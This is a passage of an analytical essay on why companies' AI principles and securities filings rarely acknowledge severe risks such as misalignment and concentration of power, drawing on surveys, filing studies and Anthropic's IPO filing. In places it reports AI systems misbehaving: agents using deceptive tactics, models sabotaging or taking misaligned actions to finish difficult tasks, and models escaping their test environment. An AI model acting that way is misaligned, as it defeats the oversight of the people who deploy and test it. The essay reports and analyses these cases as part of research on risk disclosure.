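The experts also judged who should deal with each risk. They rated the responsibility of general-purpose AI developers highest for misalignment and dangerous capabilities, at 4.9 out of 5. Thirteen of the 100 largest companies develop general-purpose AI. Of these, 11 acknowledged the risk of discrimination, eight acknowledged weapons and cyberattacks, four acknowledged dangerous capabilities, and two acknowledged misalignment.

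The two companies were Google and IBM, and neither said much in the passages that Saeri and colleagues quote. Google wrote in the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework that protection against AI acting against humans "may require additional Framework components". IBM warned that AI agents might use deceptive tactics to reach a goal, but its list of "misaligned actions" also includes the different problem of people using agents for unintended purposes.

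The gap between 11 and two is not due to sampling chance, because the 13 are all the developers in the largest 100. The choice of companies matters more. The group includes Apple, the chipmaker AMD and the phone operator China Mobile, and only Google, Meta and Alibaba work in AI mainly as builders of general-purpose models. The survey also left out OpenAI and Anthropic, which are unlisted and have both written about severe risks for years. The 15% figure therefore describes large listed companies that build general-purpose models, not the leading AI laboratories.

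The figure is probably also a little low. Saeri and colleagues left out model cards and similar reports on individual models, where developers are likely to describe tests for deception. They finished searching in February 2026, apart from corrections that companies sent in June, so they could not count Microsoft's draft code of conduct, which appeared in September.

### How much of the misuse is ordinary crime

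People sometimes say that companies ignore the misuse of AI along with the other severe risks. The survey contradicts this, since weapons and cyberattacks came second only to discrimination. But the category is very wide, running from cheaper malware to nuclear weapons. The four example passages in the supplement differ a good deal:

| Company | What it warned about | Who would suffer |
|---|---|---|
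| Google | A model that could fully automate attacks on organisations with weak security | Other organisations |
| Microsoft | A model that helps someone carry out highly disruptive attacks, including on critical infrastructure | The public |
| T-Mobile US | Attackers who use AI to get past security controls and hide the evidence | T-Mobile |
| PepsiCo | Criminals who use AI to improve their malware or write more of it | PepsiCo |

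Google and Microsoft described severe harm that their own models might make possible, while T-Mobile and PepsiCo described ordinary cybercrime against themselves, which AI makes worse. A company can warn about attacks on itself without admitting that its products could hurt anyone.

Saeri and colleagues don't say how many of the 35 companies gave each kind of warning, and four chosen examples can't show the proportions. However, their figures for each type of company allow a rough guess. Eight of the 35 build general-purpose models. The other 27, including nine banks and other financial companies, have no such model for an attacker to misuse. If all eight developers warned of mass harm and nobody else did, mass harm would account for 23% of the acknowledgements. The true share could be lower, because a developer may have written only about attacks on itself, or higher, because a defence company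 might well have written about weapons.

Companies do acknowledge misuse, but probably mostly crimes against themselves. The data are public, so someone could settle the question by rereading the passages from those 35 companies.

### Mostly annual reports

Of the 539 documents, 223 were annual reports and only 64 were overviews of a company's approach to AI or statements of AI principles. The survey is therefore weak evidence of what AI ethics statements contain. A company that acknowledged the risk of discrimination may have done so only in a warning to shareholders, and many of the companies that did not mention it may never have published AI principles.

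The limitation matters less for the rarest risks. If Saeri and colleagues found no mention of concentration of power as a risk in any of a company's documents, the company's principles presumably don't acknowledge it either, unless the search missed them. To catch such misses, they emailed the companies to invite corrections, and 16 of the 173 that received the email responded.

Of the 100 largest companies, 71 described at least one measure against AI risks, while 68 acknowledged a risk. At least three therefore described a measure without acknowledging any risk, so a company's failure to mention a risk doesn't prove that it has done nothing about it.

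### Incidents and the filings that came before them

Unlike AI principles, US securities filings are compulsory, and a misleading one can lead to fines and lawsuits. To study which AI risks companies disclose under this duty, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, collected 9,001 incidents in which AI had caused harm since 2016 and 18,229 securities filings from 328 companies. For the 1,901 incidents where a company involved had filings both before and after, they checked whether it had disclosed that type of risk, using the same list of 24 risk types. A language model did most of the coding and agreed closely with a person on a sample of 100 incidents (kappa 0.92).

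In 950 of the 1,901 cases (50%), the company disclosed the type of risk involved neither before the incident nor in its next filing. In 845 cases it disclosed the risk both times, in 99 only afterwards, and in seven only beforehand. Companies disclosed the relevant risk for 67% of system failures, such as unreliable software, false answers and attacks on an AI system, but for 2% of harms to social systems, which here means disinformation and surveillance, damage to shared sources of information, and concentration of power.

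Two incidents from November 2024 illustrate these numbers. Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die after the student asked for help with coursework. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had already told investors that its AI might produce "harmful content", which could bring "reputational harm and increased liability exposure". In the same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60% to 80%, threatening their income and press freedom. Alphabet had not disclosed a risk matching this harm, and it didn't disclose one in its next filing.

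US filings follow financial materiality, the rule that a company has to disclose only what matters to investors. A chatbot that tells users to die may lead to lawsuits and lost customers, so investors would want to know. The loss of traffic hurt the news outlets and their readers but probably cost Alphabet little. Under impact materiality, a company should also disclose harm it may do to others, even if that harm costs the company nothing, so Alphabet would have had to consider both incidents. Some European rules combine the two as "double materiality", but none of the ten topics in the EU's sustainability reporting standards is specifically about AI.

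Under a standard of financial materiality, a large enough company can leave out even obvious physical injuries. In December 2018, a robot in an Amazon warehouse punctured a can of bear repellent, and 24 workers went to hospital. Amazon named no harm from AI in its filings before or after the accident. Such an accident is serious for the workers, but it might not matter to a reasonable investor in a company of Amazon's size.

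The 2% figure depends partly on how narrow the risk categories are. When Allmendinger and colleagues matched incidents and filings by seven broad domains, the share of social harms that companies never disclosed fell from 98% to 58%. Their defence of the narrower categories is convincing, because the broad ones count a warning that a chatbot may give wrong answers as a warning about damage to a whole country's news. Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft account for 76% of the matched incidents, so the results mostly describe those five companies. Neither group of harms includes misalignment, and records of past incidents can't show how companies treat a catastrophe that hasn't happened.

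The share of incidents involving a risk that companies never disclosed fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. For discrimination and toxic content that demean or harm whole groups, the share fell from 85% before 2024 to 3% since. For social harms, it barely changed, from 99% to 96%. A general delay in disclosure therefore doesn't fully explain why companies omit social harms.

Companies' additions were often vague. When companies had disclosed the risk involved in an incident both before and after it happened, they left the passage unchanged in 45% of cases and revised it without adding anything about that risk in another 44%. They reported fewer than 2% of the incidents.

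### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's filing of October 2026 went much further. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, put the filing's risk factors section at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's IPO filing. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, reported that Anthropic warned investors of AI that acts harmfully on its own and told them its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place.

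Anthropic had written about most of this before, though no securities law required it to. In September 2023, it published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it describes as a framework for managing potential catastrophic risks from its models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, has a chapter on sabotage by the company's own models. Anthropic therefore can't have first acknowledged loss of control because of liability to investors.

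The filing and the voluntary texts differ more in how they describe the danger. In the February report, Anthropic assessed how likely sabotage was by examining what its training rewards and the results of tests, and concluded that its models had no dangerous and coherent goals of their own. According to a news story carried by Webull, by August it had raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" after seeing models take misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks. In the filing, the consequences include regulatory intervention and damage to its reputation that "could adversely affect our business". Anthropic added that a serious incident could affect it even if another developer's AI caused the harm.

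The risk reports contain more information about whether Claude might sabotage its users, while the filing is plainer about whether Anthropic considers human extinction possible. Neither text is neutral, because a developer has reason to sound reassuring when it explains why a model is safe enough to use, and to list every conceivable disaster when investors might sue over one it left out.

Alphabet's filings show that the law alone does not make companies give such warnings. In January 2024, its main passage on AI listed harmful content, inaccuracies, discrimination, privacy, cybersecurity and a few similar risks. That May, Google DeepMind published its framework on models that could do severe harm. Allmendinger and colleagues found that when Alphabet revised the list in February 2025, it added only "violation of rights of publicity", meaning rights over the use of people's names and likenesses.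 Alphabet and Anthropic filed under the same materiality rule. But AI is nearly all of Anthropic's business, so one disaster could destroy the company, while Alphabet also earns money from search and advertising.

### Asking companies to report more

The main attempt to standardise reporting about AI risk is the Hiroshima AI Process framework, which grew out of a G7 code of conduct. Reporting is voluntary, and nobody verifies what organisations report. The framework launched in February 2025, and twenty-four organisations reported in the first round. Reviewers found the reports too general and too different in scope to compare easily.

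Version 2.0, released in May 2026, replaces open questions with structured ones, has separate questions for model developers, application providers and deployers, and covers AI agents and systemic risks. In one question, organisations can describe situations in which their systems could pose an intolerable risk. But Saeri and colleagues point out that no question covers which risks an organisation faces or which measure addresses which risk. A company could therefore complete the form by describing its committees and procedures without naming any risks.

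They propose a scheme with three tiers:

1. Every large company reports on a few common risks, such as cyberattacks that use AI.
2. Companies also report on risks to which their industry is vulnerable. A bank would report on fraud.
3. Companies also report on risks for which their role makes them responsible. A deployer would report on what happens when several AI systems interact.

This is a sensible way to avoid asking companies about risks irrelevant to their business, such as asking a brewery about biological weapons. But it would need stricter cut-offs than the expert study supplies. If the second tier covered every risk to which experts consider an industry extremely vulnerable, banks would have to report on 17 risks and software companies on 22, while carmakers would add only environmental harm. The third tier is more promising for the severe risks, because companies that train general-purpose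 models would be asked about misalignment and dangerous capabilities even if their principles don't mention these risks.

Some evidence suggests that compulsory disclosure changes what companies do. After the United Kingdom made listed companies report their greenhouse gas emissions, those companies cut emissions by about 8% relative to European competitors. Injuries at US mines fell once operators had to include safety records in their financial filings. But emissions and injuries can be counted, so a company that reports a bad number one year has a reason to improve it the next. A company that only acknowledges that AI might be misaligned has no such number to improve.

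The strongest objection to requiring companies to disclose specific AI risks is that they would copy out the required sentences. In 2011 the US securities regulator issued guidance on disclosing cybersecurity risks. Companies then disclosed these risks whether or not they were especially exposed to them, and the disclosures became less useful for predicting which companies would suffer a breach. If every company had to mention concentration of power, the survey's figure could rise from zero to 100 within a year without any company changing its behavior. The regulator has declined to write special rules for AI and relies instead on the general test of whether a risk is material.

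Companies may also fear that naming a weakness will help attackers or draw criticism that silent competitors avoid. The fear of helping attackers seems exaggerated, since a company can say that its AI systems are vulnerable without explaining how to attack them. US companies already describe publicly how they manage cyber risk, and some give regulators the details in confidence. Few such confidential channels exist for AI outside the rules for frontier developers.

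Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that public authorities fine companies for harm to society. The harm would then be a financial risk, which companies would have to disclose under the existing rules. The EU can already fine the largest online platforms up to 6% of their worldwide turnover. Fines suit damage that has already happened and that someone can trace to a company. They are less useful against loss of control over AI, where the first serious case might be irreversible, or against a company that has become too powerful to fine.

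Reporting could still help there if the form made clear why a company had left out a risk. The international standard ISO/IEC 42001 already requires an organisation to list every control for managing AI and justify including or excluding it. A reporting framework could require the same for risks. A developer that considers concentration of power irrelevant to its business would then have to say so and give a reason that others could check.

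## Why severe risks are left out

Hardly any issuer explains why its AI ethics statement leaves out loss of control or concentration of power, so researchers have to infer the reasons. Even the reasons for publishing a statement are hard to establish. *What's Next for AI Ethics, Policy, and Governance?* (Schiff, Biddle and colleagues, 2020) describes six possible motives: to do good, gain a competitive advantage, plan changes inside the organisation, influence the world outside it, look responsible, and look like a leader. An issuer can have several at once, and the researchers had no systematic method for telling which applied. *Constructing Commercial Data Ethics* (Taylor and Dencik, 2020) drew on interviews with people in industry and found that firms vary considerably in how they use ethics.

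A single explanation is unlikely to fit every issuer. But each proposed explanation implies that issuers will name certain risks and omit others, and researchers can check this against the documents.

### Companies write about what they think is theirs to fix

In a later comparison of 112 documents, Schiff and colleagues suggested that issuers write about the problems they consider their responsibility. If so, a bank will leave misalignment to the companies that train models, and those companies will write about it.

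Saeri and colleagues found that, among the 100 largest listed companies, only some in the information sector, which includes software and telecoms, acknowledged misalignment. Banks did not, as expected. But only two of the 13 companies in the group that build general-purpose models acknowledged it, although developers were expected to.

Saeri and colleagues also found no apparent relationship between how responsible experts held companies for a risk and whether the companies acknowledged it. For deployers, a relationship would have been very hard to detect because the experts rated their responsibility between 3.7 and 4.7 out of 5 for every risk. The ratings varied more for infrastructure providers, which supply computing power, cloud services or data. Experts held these companies less responsible for discrimination than for any other risk, yet 12 of the 25 acknowledged it. None acknowledged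 concentration of power, although experts rated their responsibility for it sixth highest among the 23 risks.

Schiff and colleagues were writing about the responsibility companies perceive, which may be narrower than the responsibility experts assign to them. That is a fair defence, but it needs evidence of companies' views from outside the statements. Otherwise the argument is circular, because the only sign that a company thinks a risk is someone else's responsibility is that its statement omits the risk.

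The people who draft a statement may also have less power than the company does. Deng and colleagues found that responsible AI work in industry has become more professional and routine, but staff often lack the training and organisational support to do it well. A team like this can usually check a model for bias, but it probably can't delay a release or stop the company from buying its competitors, so it has little reason to promise either. This might explain why developers omit risks that are plainly theirs, but it is only an inference, because their review covers how staff do responsible AI work, and drafting principles is at most a small part of that.

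### Companies name risks they have tools for

Hagendorff noticed that the issues that guidelines name most often, such as accountability, privacy and fairness, are those for which technical fixes exist or are in development. Google, Microsoft and Facebook had all released tools for examining bias by the time he wrote.

Greene, Hoffmann and Stark reached a similar conclusion in *Better, Nicer, Clearer, Fairer*, a close reading of seven statements, including those of OpenAI and the Partnership on AI. The issuers treated ethics as a matter of design and gave business decisions less scrutiny. Facial recognition, an example from outside the seven statements, used to perform badly on people with dark skin. Microsoft treated this as a fault and improved the software. The technologist Nabil Hassein raised a question that better software can't answer: whose interests would it serve if machines could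 reliably identify Black people, given how often the police have targeted them?

Greene and colleagues also found that the Montreal Declaration, drafted by academics and industry practitioners, raises a severe risk and then drops it. The Declaration includes a question about the concentration of power and wealth in a small number of AI companies, but the principle that follows is about developing AI that promotes justice and reduces discrimination. Developers can work on that without any company becoming less powerful.

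According to Greene and colleagues, none of the seven statements offered "not building" as an alternative. The Toronto Declaration, written by human rights organisations, came closest, saying companies should "consider" not deploying a system if its risks were too high. The finding holds less well outside their sample, which ended in May 2018. A month later, Google listed four kinds of application it would not pursue. Greene and colleagues also overstate how little the seven statements said about business decisions. In its charter, which they quote, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a careful rival that was close to building artificial general intelligence.

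A bigger problem for this explanation is that issuers clearly do name some subjects for which they have no technical fix. Of the 21 guidelines in Hagendorff's own table, 15 discussed the common good, sustainability or well-being, the same number as discussed safety and cybersecurity, and eight discussed the future of employment, although no toolkit can measure the common good or restore lost jobs.

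A company may also have tools for addressing a risk without naming that risk in its principles. Google tests its models for abilities that could undermine human control, and describes this in its framework, but its principles mention only "human oversight". It is also unclear whether the tools or the principles come first. A company may promise fairness because it can already measure bias, or it may develop the measurement tool after making the promise. Finding out would require comparing the dates of each company's tools and principles.

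### Companies name harms that cost them money

A harm that leads to lawsuits, fines or lost customers hurts the company as well as the victim. If companies mainly name such harms, their statements will cover discrimination, because a rejected job applicant can sue, and leave out damage spread so widely that nobody has a legal claim.

Saeri and colleagues found that acknowledgement of a risk rose by 7.4 points with each step in a sector's vulnerability to it. This fits self-interest better than the idea that companies write about what is theirs to fix, because the experts were rating how exposed a sector was to a risk and how badly the sector itself would be hurt. The effect is modest. Even where a sector was extremely vulnerable to a risk, its companies failed to acknowledge it 77% of the time.

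Allmendinger and colleagues have stronger evidence from US securities filings. Companies did not disclose the relevant risk, either before or after the incident, in 41% of incidents that harmed individuals or organisations, 53% of those that harmed groups, and 78% of those that harmed society.

They also checked whether companies might be disclosing many risks and matching some incidents by luck. They shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents within a year 1,000 times. By chance, companies would have disclosed the relevant risk in advance for 29% of harms to social systems, but the actual figure was 1%. The gap also exists within single companies. Alphabet had disclosed the relevant risk before 66% of its system failures and before none of its social harms.

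Companies' disclosures after an incident fit the same pattern. In 50 cases, AI had devalued creative or economic work and the company had not previously disclosed that risk. The company disclosed it by its next filing in 17 of those cases. In 62 such cases involving disinformation or surveillance, no company did. The threat of lawsuits may explain the difference, since a publisher can sue over copied books, but it is hard to see who could sue because the public is worse informed.

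There are three reasons for caution. First, filings have to cover only what matters to investors, so a company that leaves out harms that cost it nothing may just be following the rule. Companies writing AI principles are under no such rule and could have different reasons for omitting harms. Second, Allmendinger and colleagues observed disclosures but not costs, so they can't say whether an undisclosed harm cost the company anything. Third, companies failed to disclose more than half of the privacy and discrimination incidents, although people harmed in these ways can often sue or complain.

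Outside the filings, the clearest case of a company responding to pressure is Google's 2018 promise not to build weapons. Google made it after employees had petitioned and resigned, and losing engineers is expensive. Pressure is a weaker explanation for why OpenAI and Anthropic wrote about severe risks, because no investor, court or regulator was making them do it.

Even a company that takes loss of control seriously has less financial reason to write about it than the size of the possible harm would suggest. A disaster could destroy the company, but its shareholders can lose no more than they have invested. A harm a hundred times larger than the company's value therefore costs them no more than one that just bankrupts it. Nobody has a claim before a disaster happens, and the company may have no money left to pay claims afterwards.

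### Companies want to avoid regulation

Wagner (2018), in *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, argues that companies and governments both treat ethics as an easy alternative to law. In one of Wagner's examples, a member of Google DeepMind's ethics team repeatedly stressed on a conference panel how ethically the company acted. She blamed the British government for the sharing of 1.6 million people's health data with DeepMind without a legal basis. Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, also describes people using ethics to support deregulation, but warns against concluding that ethics is only a cover for bad behaviour.

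There is some evidence for this motive. Schiff, Biddle and colleagues quote a Microsoft book that recommends giving everyone "sufficient time to identify and articulate key principles" before regulating. In the later comparison, only about one in five company documents went beyond a cursory mention of a law, compared with one in three from non-governmental organisations and more than half from public bodies. Schiff and colleagues caution that this difference may be innocent, because public bodies were often preparing regulation while companies were mostly telling customers about their own practices.

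The wish to avoid regulation may explain why companies publish principles, but it explains less well which risks they choose to name. Companies constantly name privacy and discrimination, which are among the most heavily regulated subjects that AI touches. Severe risks may be different, because a company that admits to them might invite much stricter rules, such as a licence for every powerful model.

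However, some developers have raised these risks themselves by asking for laws on them. The Next Web reported in October 2026, in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, that Anthropic had been circulating a bill in Congress that would let the government block a model by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. It would also have overridden some state laws, though Anthropic promised to rewrite that wording. Anthropic may have wanted protection from a catastrophe, a mild law in place of a strict one, or both.

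Some critics make the opposite accusation. Tafani, in *What's wrong with AI ethics narratives*, argues that technology companies use science fiction to distract the public from injustices that would be expensive to correct, and so escape regulation. But if avoiding regulation can explain both why a company warns about superintelligence and why it says nothing about it, it can't explain why a company does one rather than the other. Particular companies may well have this motive, but to show that, a researcher would need to know what a company was telling lawmakers while it drafted its principles.

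### Later issuers copy earlier ones

Most organisations had never written AI principles before 2016, and the easiest way to start is to look at someone else's. The sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell argued in 1983 that organisations in the same field grow alike partly because they imitate each other when they are unsure what to do. They also cited pressure from laws and powerful partners, and staff who trained in the same professions. Any of these could make an early list of principles the standard one, so that later lists leave out the same things.

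Some of this has certainly happened. The Information Technology Industry Council's principles share phrases with the earlier Asilomar principles. Schiff, Biddle and colleagues noted that the AI strategies of Australia, India, Mexico, New Zealand and Tunisia cite those of other countries. Mexico was proud to join what it called an "elite club". But these are governments, and a strategy can cite another without borrowing its list of risks.

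Allmendinger and colleagues found evidence in securities filings that companies were not simply imitating each other. Companies began to disclose the same types of AI risk around the same time, after the release of ChatGPT, rather than following the companies that had disclosed them first. This suggests that they were all reacting to the same event. But the changes would also look simultaneous if the companies' lawyers were reading each other's drafts or using the same advice.

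A deeper problem with the copying explanation is that several early texts, including the Asilomar principles, IEEE's first draft and OpenAI's charter, did cover severe risks. Anyone looking for a model in 2018 could have copied those passages. Copying can spread an omission once it is established, but it doesn't explain why issuers copied fairness and left out existential risk.

Nobody seems to have compared the wording of a large number of statements in chronological order. Doing so would be fairly easy and would show how much of the apparent agreement on AI ethics is repetition of earlier statements.

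### The authors don't believe in the risks, or work in a different field

Some authors leave out severe risks because they don't believe the risks are real. The BCS letter against "AI doom" stated this view openly. Schiff and colleagues found that most of the early texts that raised existential threats also played them down.

Hagendorff suggested in 2019 that the guidelines leave out severe risks because their writers had technical knowledge. Computer scientists wrote most of the guidelines, and in his view fear of superintelligence was more common among people without technical experience in AI, such as Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Bill Gates. This explanation doesn't fit the documents well, because OpenAI's staff and IEEE's engineers had plenty of technical experience and still wrote about the dangers of superintelligence. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known AI researchers,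 later signed public warnings.

He also linked the narrowness of the guidelines to men's dominance of the field. Women made up 37% of the authors named in the documents, and he thought the reports from AI Now, a research institute led mainly by women, paid more attention to AI's social and ecological setting. But all three of those reports came from one institute, so the difference could reflect its mission rather than the authors' gender.

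A split between two groups of researchers is a more convincing explanation for the omission of severe risks than a difference in technical knowledge. Greene and colleagues trace much of the academic work on AI ethics to White House reports on "big data" from 2014 to 2016. The reports covered algorithms that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a flat, and framed the problem in terms of American civil rights law. Computer scientists then developed ways to measure discrimination, and a series of meetings on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning grew into an annual conference. People worried about loss of control over AI mostly published elsewhere, and many still call their subject "AI safety" rather than "AI ethics".

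When companies needed principles in 2018, they had good reason to ask people who called themselves AI ethicists, whose expertise was mainly in bias. A later document on dangerous capabilities would go to a safety team. This division of work explains why Google says a good deal about loss of control in one document and almost nothing in another. Disbelief can't explain the difference, because Google wouldn't have written a framework for the risk if the company as a whole dismissed it.

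There is little direct evidence, because researchers rarely know who drafted a company's principles. Schiff and colleagues found that about three-quarters of company documents came from a single organisation or a small private group, while half of the public ones involved many people or organisations. Documents with less participation also covered fewer topics. The researchers call that result inconclusive, and differences in document length could explain some of it. But a small group from one field can easily miss a subject that wider consultation would have raised.

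### Public fear doesn't explain the choice

Issuers do not simply write about whatever frightens the public, or they would mention loss of control often. Hardly any large company's documents acknowledged misalignment, yet in a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 73% of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival (Our World in Data, *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI*, 2026).

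The comparison is rough because the poll came months after most of the documents and covered one country, while many of the companies are based elsewhere. People may also tell a pollster they are concerned about extinction but never think of it when choosing a bank. Still, the gap is so large that public concern can't have much influence on whether companies include severe risks in their documents.

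Public concern could even keep severe risks out of ethics statements, since a company selling an AI product to nervous customers may prefer not to remind them of the worst that AI could do. The poll can't test this, but it does suggest that fear matters to a company only when frightened people can hurt the business, such as by canceling a subscription or resigning.

### The case for leaving severe risks out

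These explanations mostly treat the omission as a failing. But an issuer might have left out severe risks because that was the right decision.

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support. Some authors calculated catastrophic tipping points from speculative assumptions. Others tied the danger to machines becoming conscious, and one expected AI to develop motives after realising that it could die. Nobody can prove or disprove these scenarios, so Bareis and colleagues recommend focusing less on the worst possible outcome and more on how companies and governments are building AI into society now.

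A second argument is about who benefits from warnings of severe risk. Bareis and colleagues cite critics who regard talk of uncontrollable AI as a political manoeuvre that takes money and attention from present harms. Tafani makes a similar complaint about technology companies. A developer that warns about the power of future AI is also advertising its products, and a company that doesn't sell such products has no obligation to help promote them.

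The third argument is that most issuers, such as banks and hospitals, can't do anything about severe risks, so a statement full of them would be a worse guide for staff.

The argument from speculation was stronger when Bareis and colleagues searched for papers, in September 2024. Saeri and colleagues write that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete on their own has doubled about every seven months since 2019, and that by mid-2026 the best systems performed at expert level in many professions. At that rate, agents could complete tasks about twelve times as long in October 2026 as when the search took place:

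$$2^{25/7} \approx 12$$

Agents have also begun to do some of the things that seemed speculative. OpenAI's models escaped their test environment, and Anthropic's took misaligned actions to finish difficult tasks. Neither required a machine to be conscious, so the weak definitions that Bareis and colleagues found in the literature are no reason to dismiss either case.

These incidents are far less severe than human extinction, and they don't fix the problems with the tipping-point calculations. But a company can acknowledge the risk of losing control of AI without expecting extinction. It only has to think the risk is relevant to its work, which is hard to deny for a developer whose models have already acted against its intentions.

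Bareis and colleagues may also have made the literature look weaker than it is. They noted that most of the debate takes place outside peer-reviewed journals, then reviewed only articles from two journal databases. That is a reasonable way to judge academic standards, but it would miss most of what developers and testing organisations have published about how models behave.

The argument about who benefits has some force against developers, who have an interest in seeming powerful. But if warnings about misalignment were good publicity, one would expect more than two of the 13 large developers to have made them. The argument also fails completely for concentration of power, a severe risk that none of the 100 largest companies acknowledged. The critics whom Bareis and colleagues cite want more attention to two forms of this risk, the monopoly power of large technology companies and society's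 dependence on privately owned infrastructure. People who think existential risk is a distraction should find this omission at least as bad as anyone else does.

The strongest argument for leaving out severe risks is that the organization issuing the statement can't affect them. A hospital can reasonably leave out biological weapons on these grounds, but not the question of whether its staff could shut down its own AI agents. The argument doesn't apply to AI developers.

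### How well each explanation is supported

| Explanation | Best evidence for it | Main problem | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to the company | Filings rarely cover harms to society, even when the same company discloses system failures | Filings are meant to cover financial risks; few tests on voluntary texts | Strongest |
| Separate fields and teams | The same company covers loss of control in one document and omits it from another | Little is known about who drafts principles | Fairly good |
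| Responsibility | Deployers leave misalignment to developers | Most large developers don't acknowledge it either | Good for deployers, poor for developers |
| Available tools | Fairness and privacy have tools and appear often | The common good has none and appears just as often as safety | Moderate |
| Disbelief | Some issuers say so | Some companies address the risk elsewhere | Good for a few issuers |
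| Copying | Some shared wording | Early texts included severe risks | Weak as a first cause |
| Avoiding regulation | Company texts say little about law | Fits both silence and warnings | Weak for the choice of risks |
| Public fear | None | Widespread fear, few acknowledgements | Contradicted |

The order of these explanations is a judgement, and cost comes first partly because researchers have tested it more thoroughly than the others. The separation between fields and teams might rank higher if someone interviewed the people who write the principles.

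Cost, tools and responsibility are hard to separate as explanations because they usually predict the same result. A company that sells hiring software can be sued for discrimination, has tools to measure it and is plainly responsible for it, so all three explanations predict that the company will mention it. The same company faces little immediate cost from concentration of power, has no tool to measure it and can say that competition authorities are responsible, so all three predict that the company will leave it out. Counting more documents therefore won't show which reason matters most.

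A change in the law might show why developers' principles leave out loss of control. Suppose a legislature made developers pay for damage done by agents that act against their instructions. The law would not immediately change the available tools or the developers' ability to prevent the damage. If their principles began to mention loss of control within a year or so, while those of developers in other countries did not, cost would be the most likely reason. If an early draft of a company's principles had a sentence on loss of control and the final version didn't, comments in the margin might also show who removed it and why.
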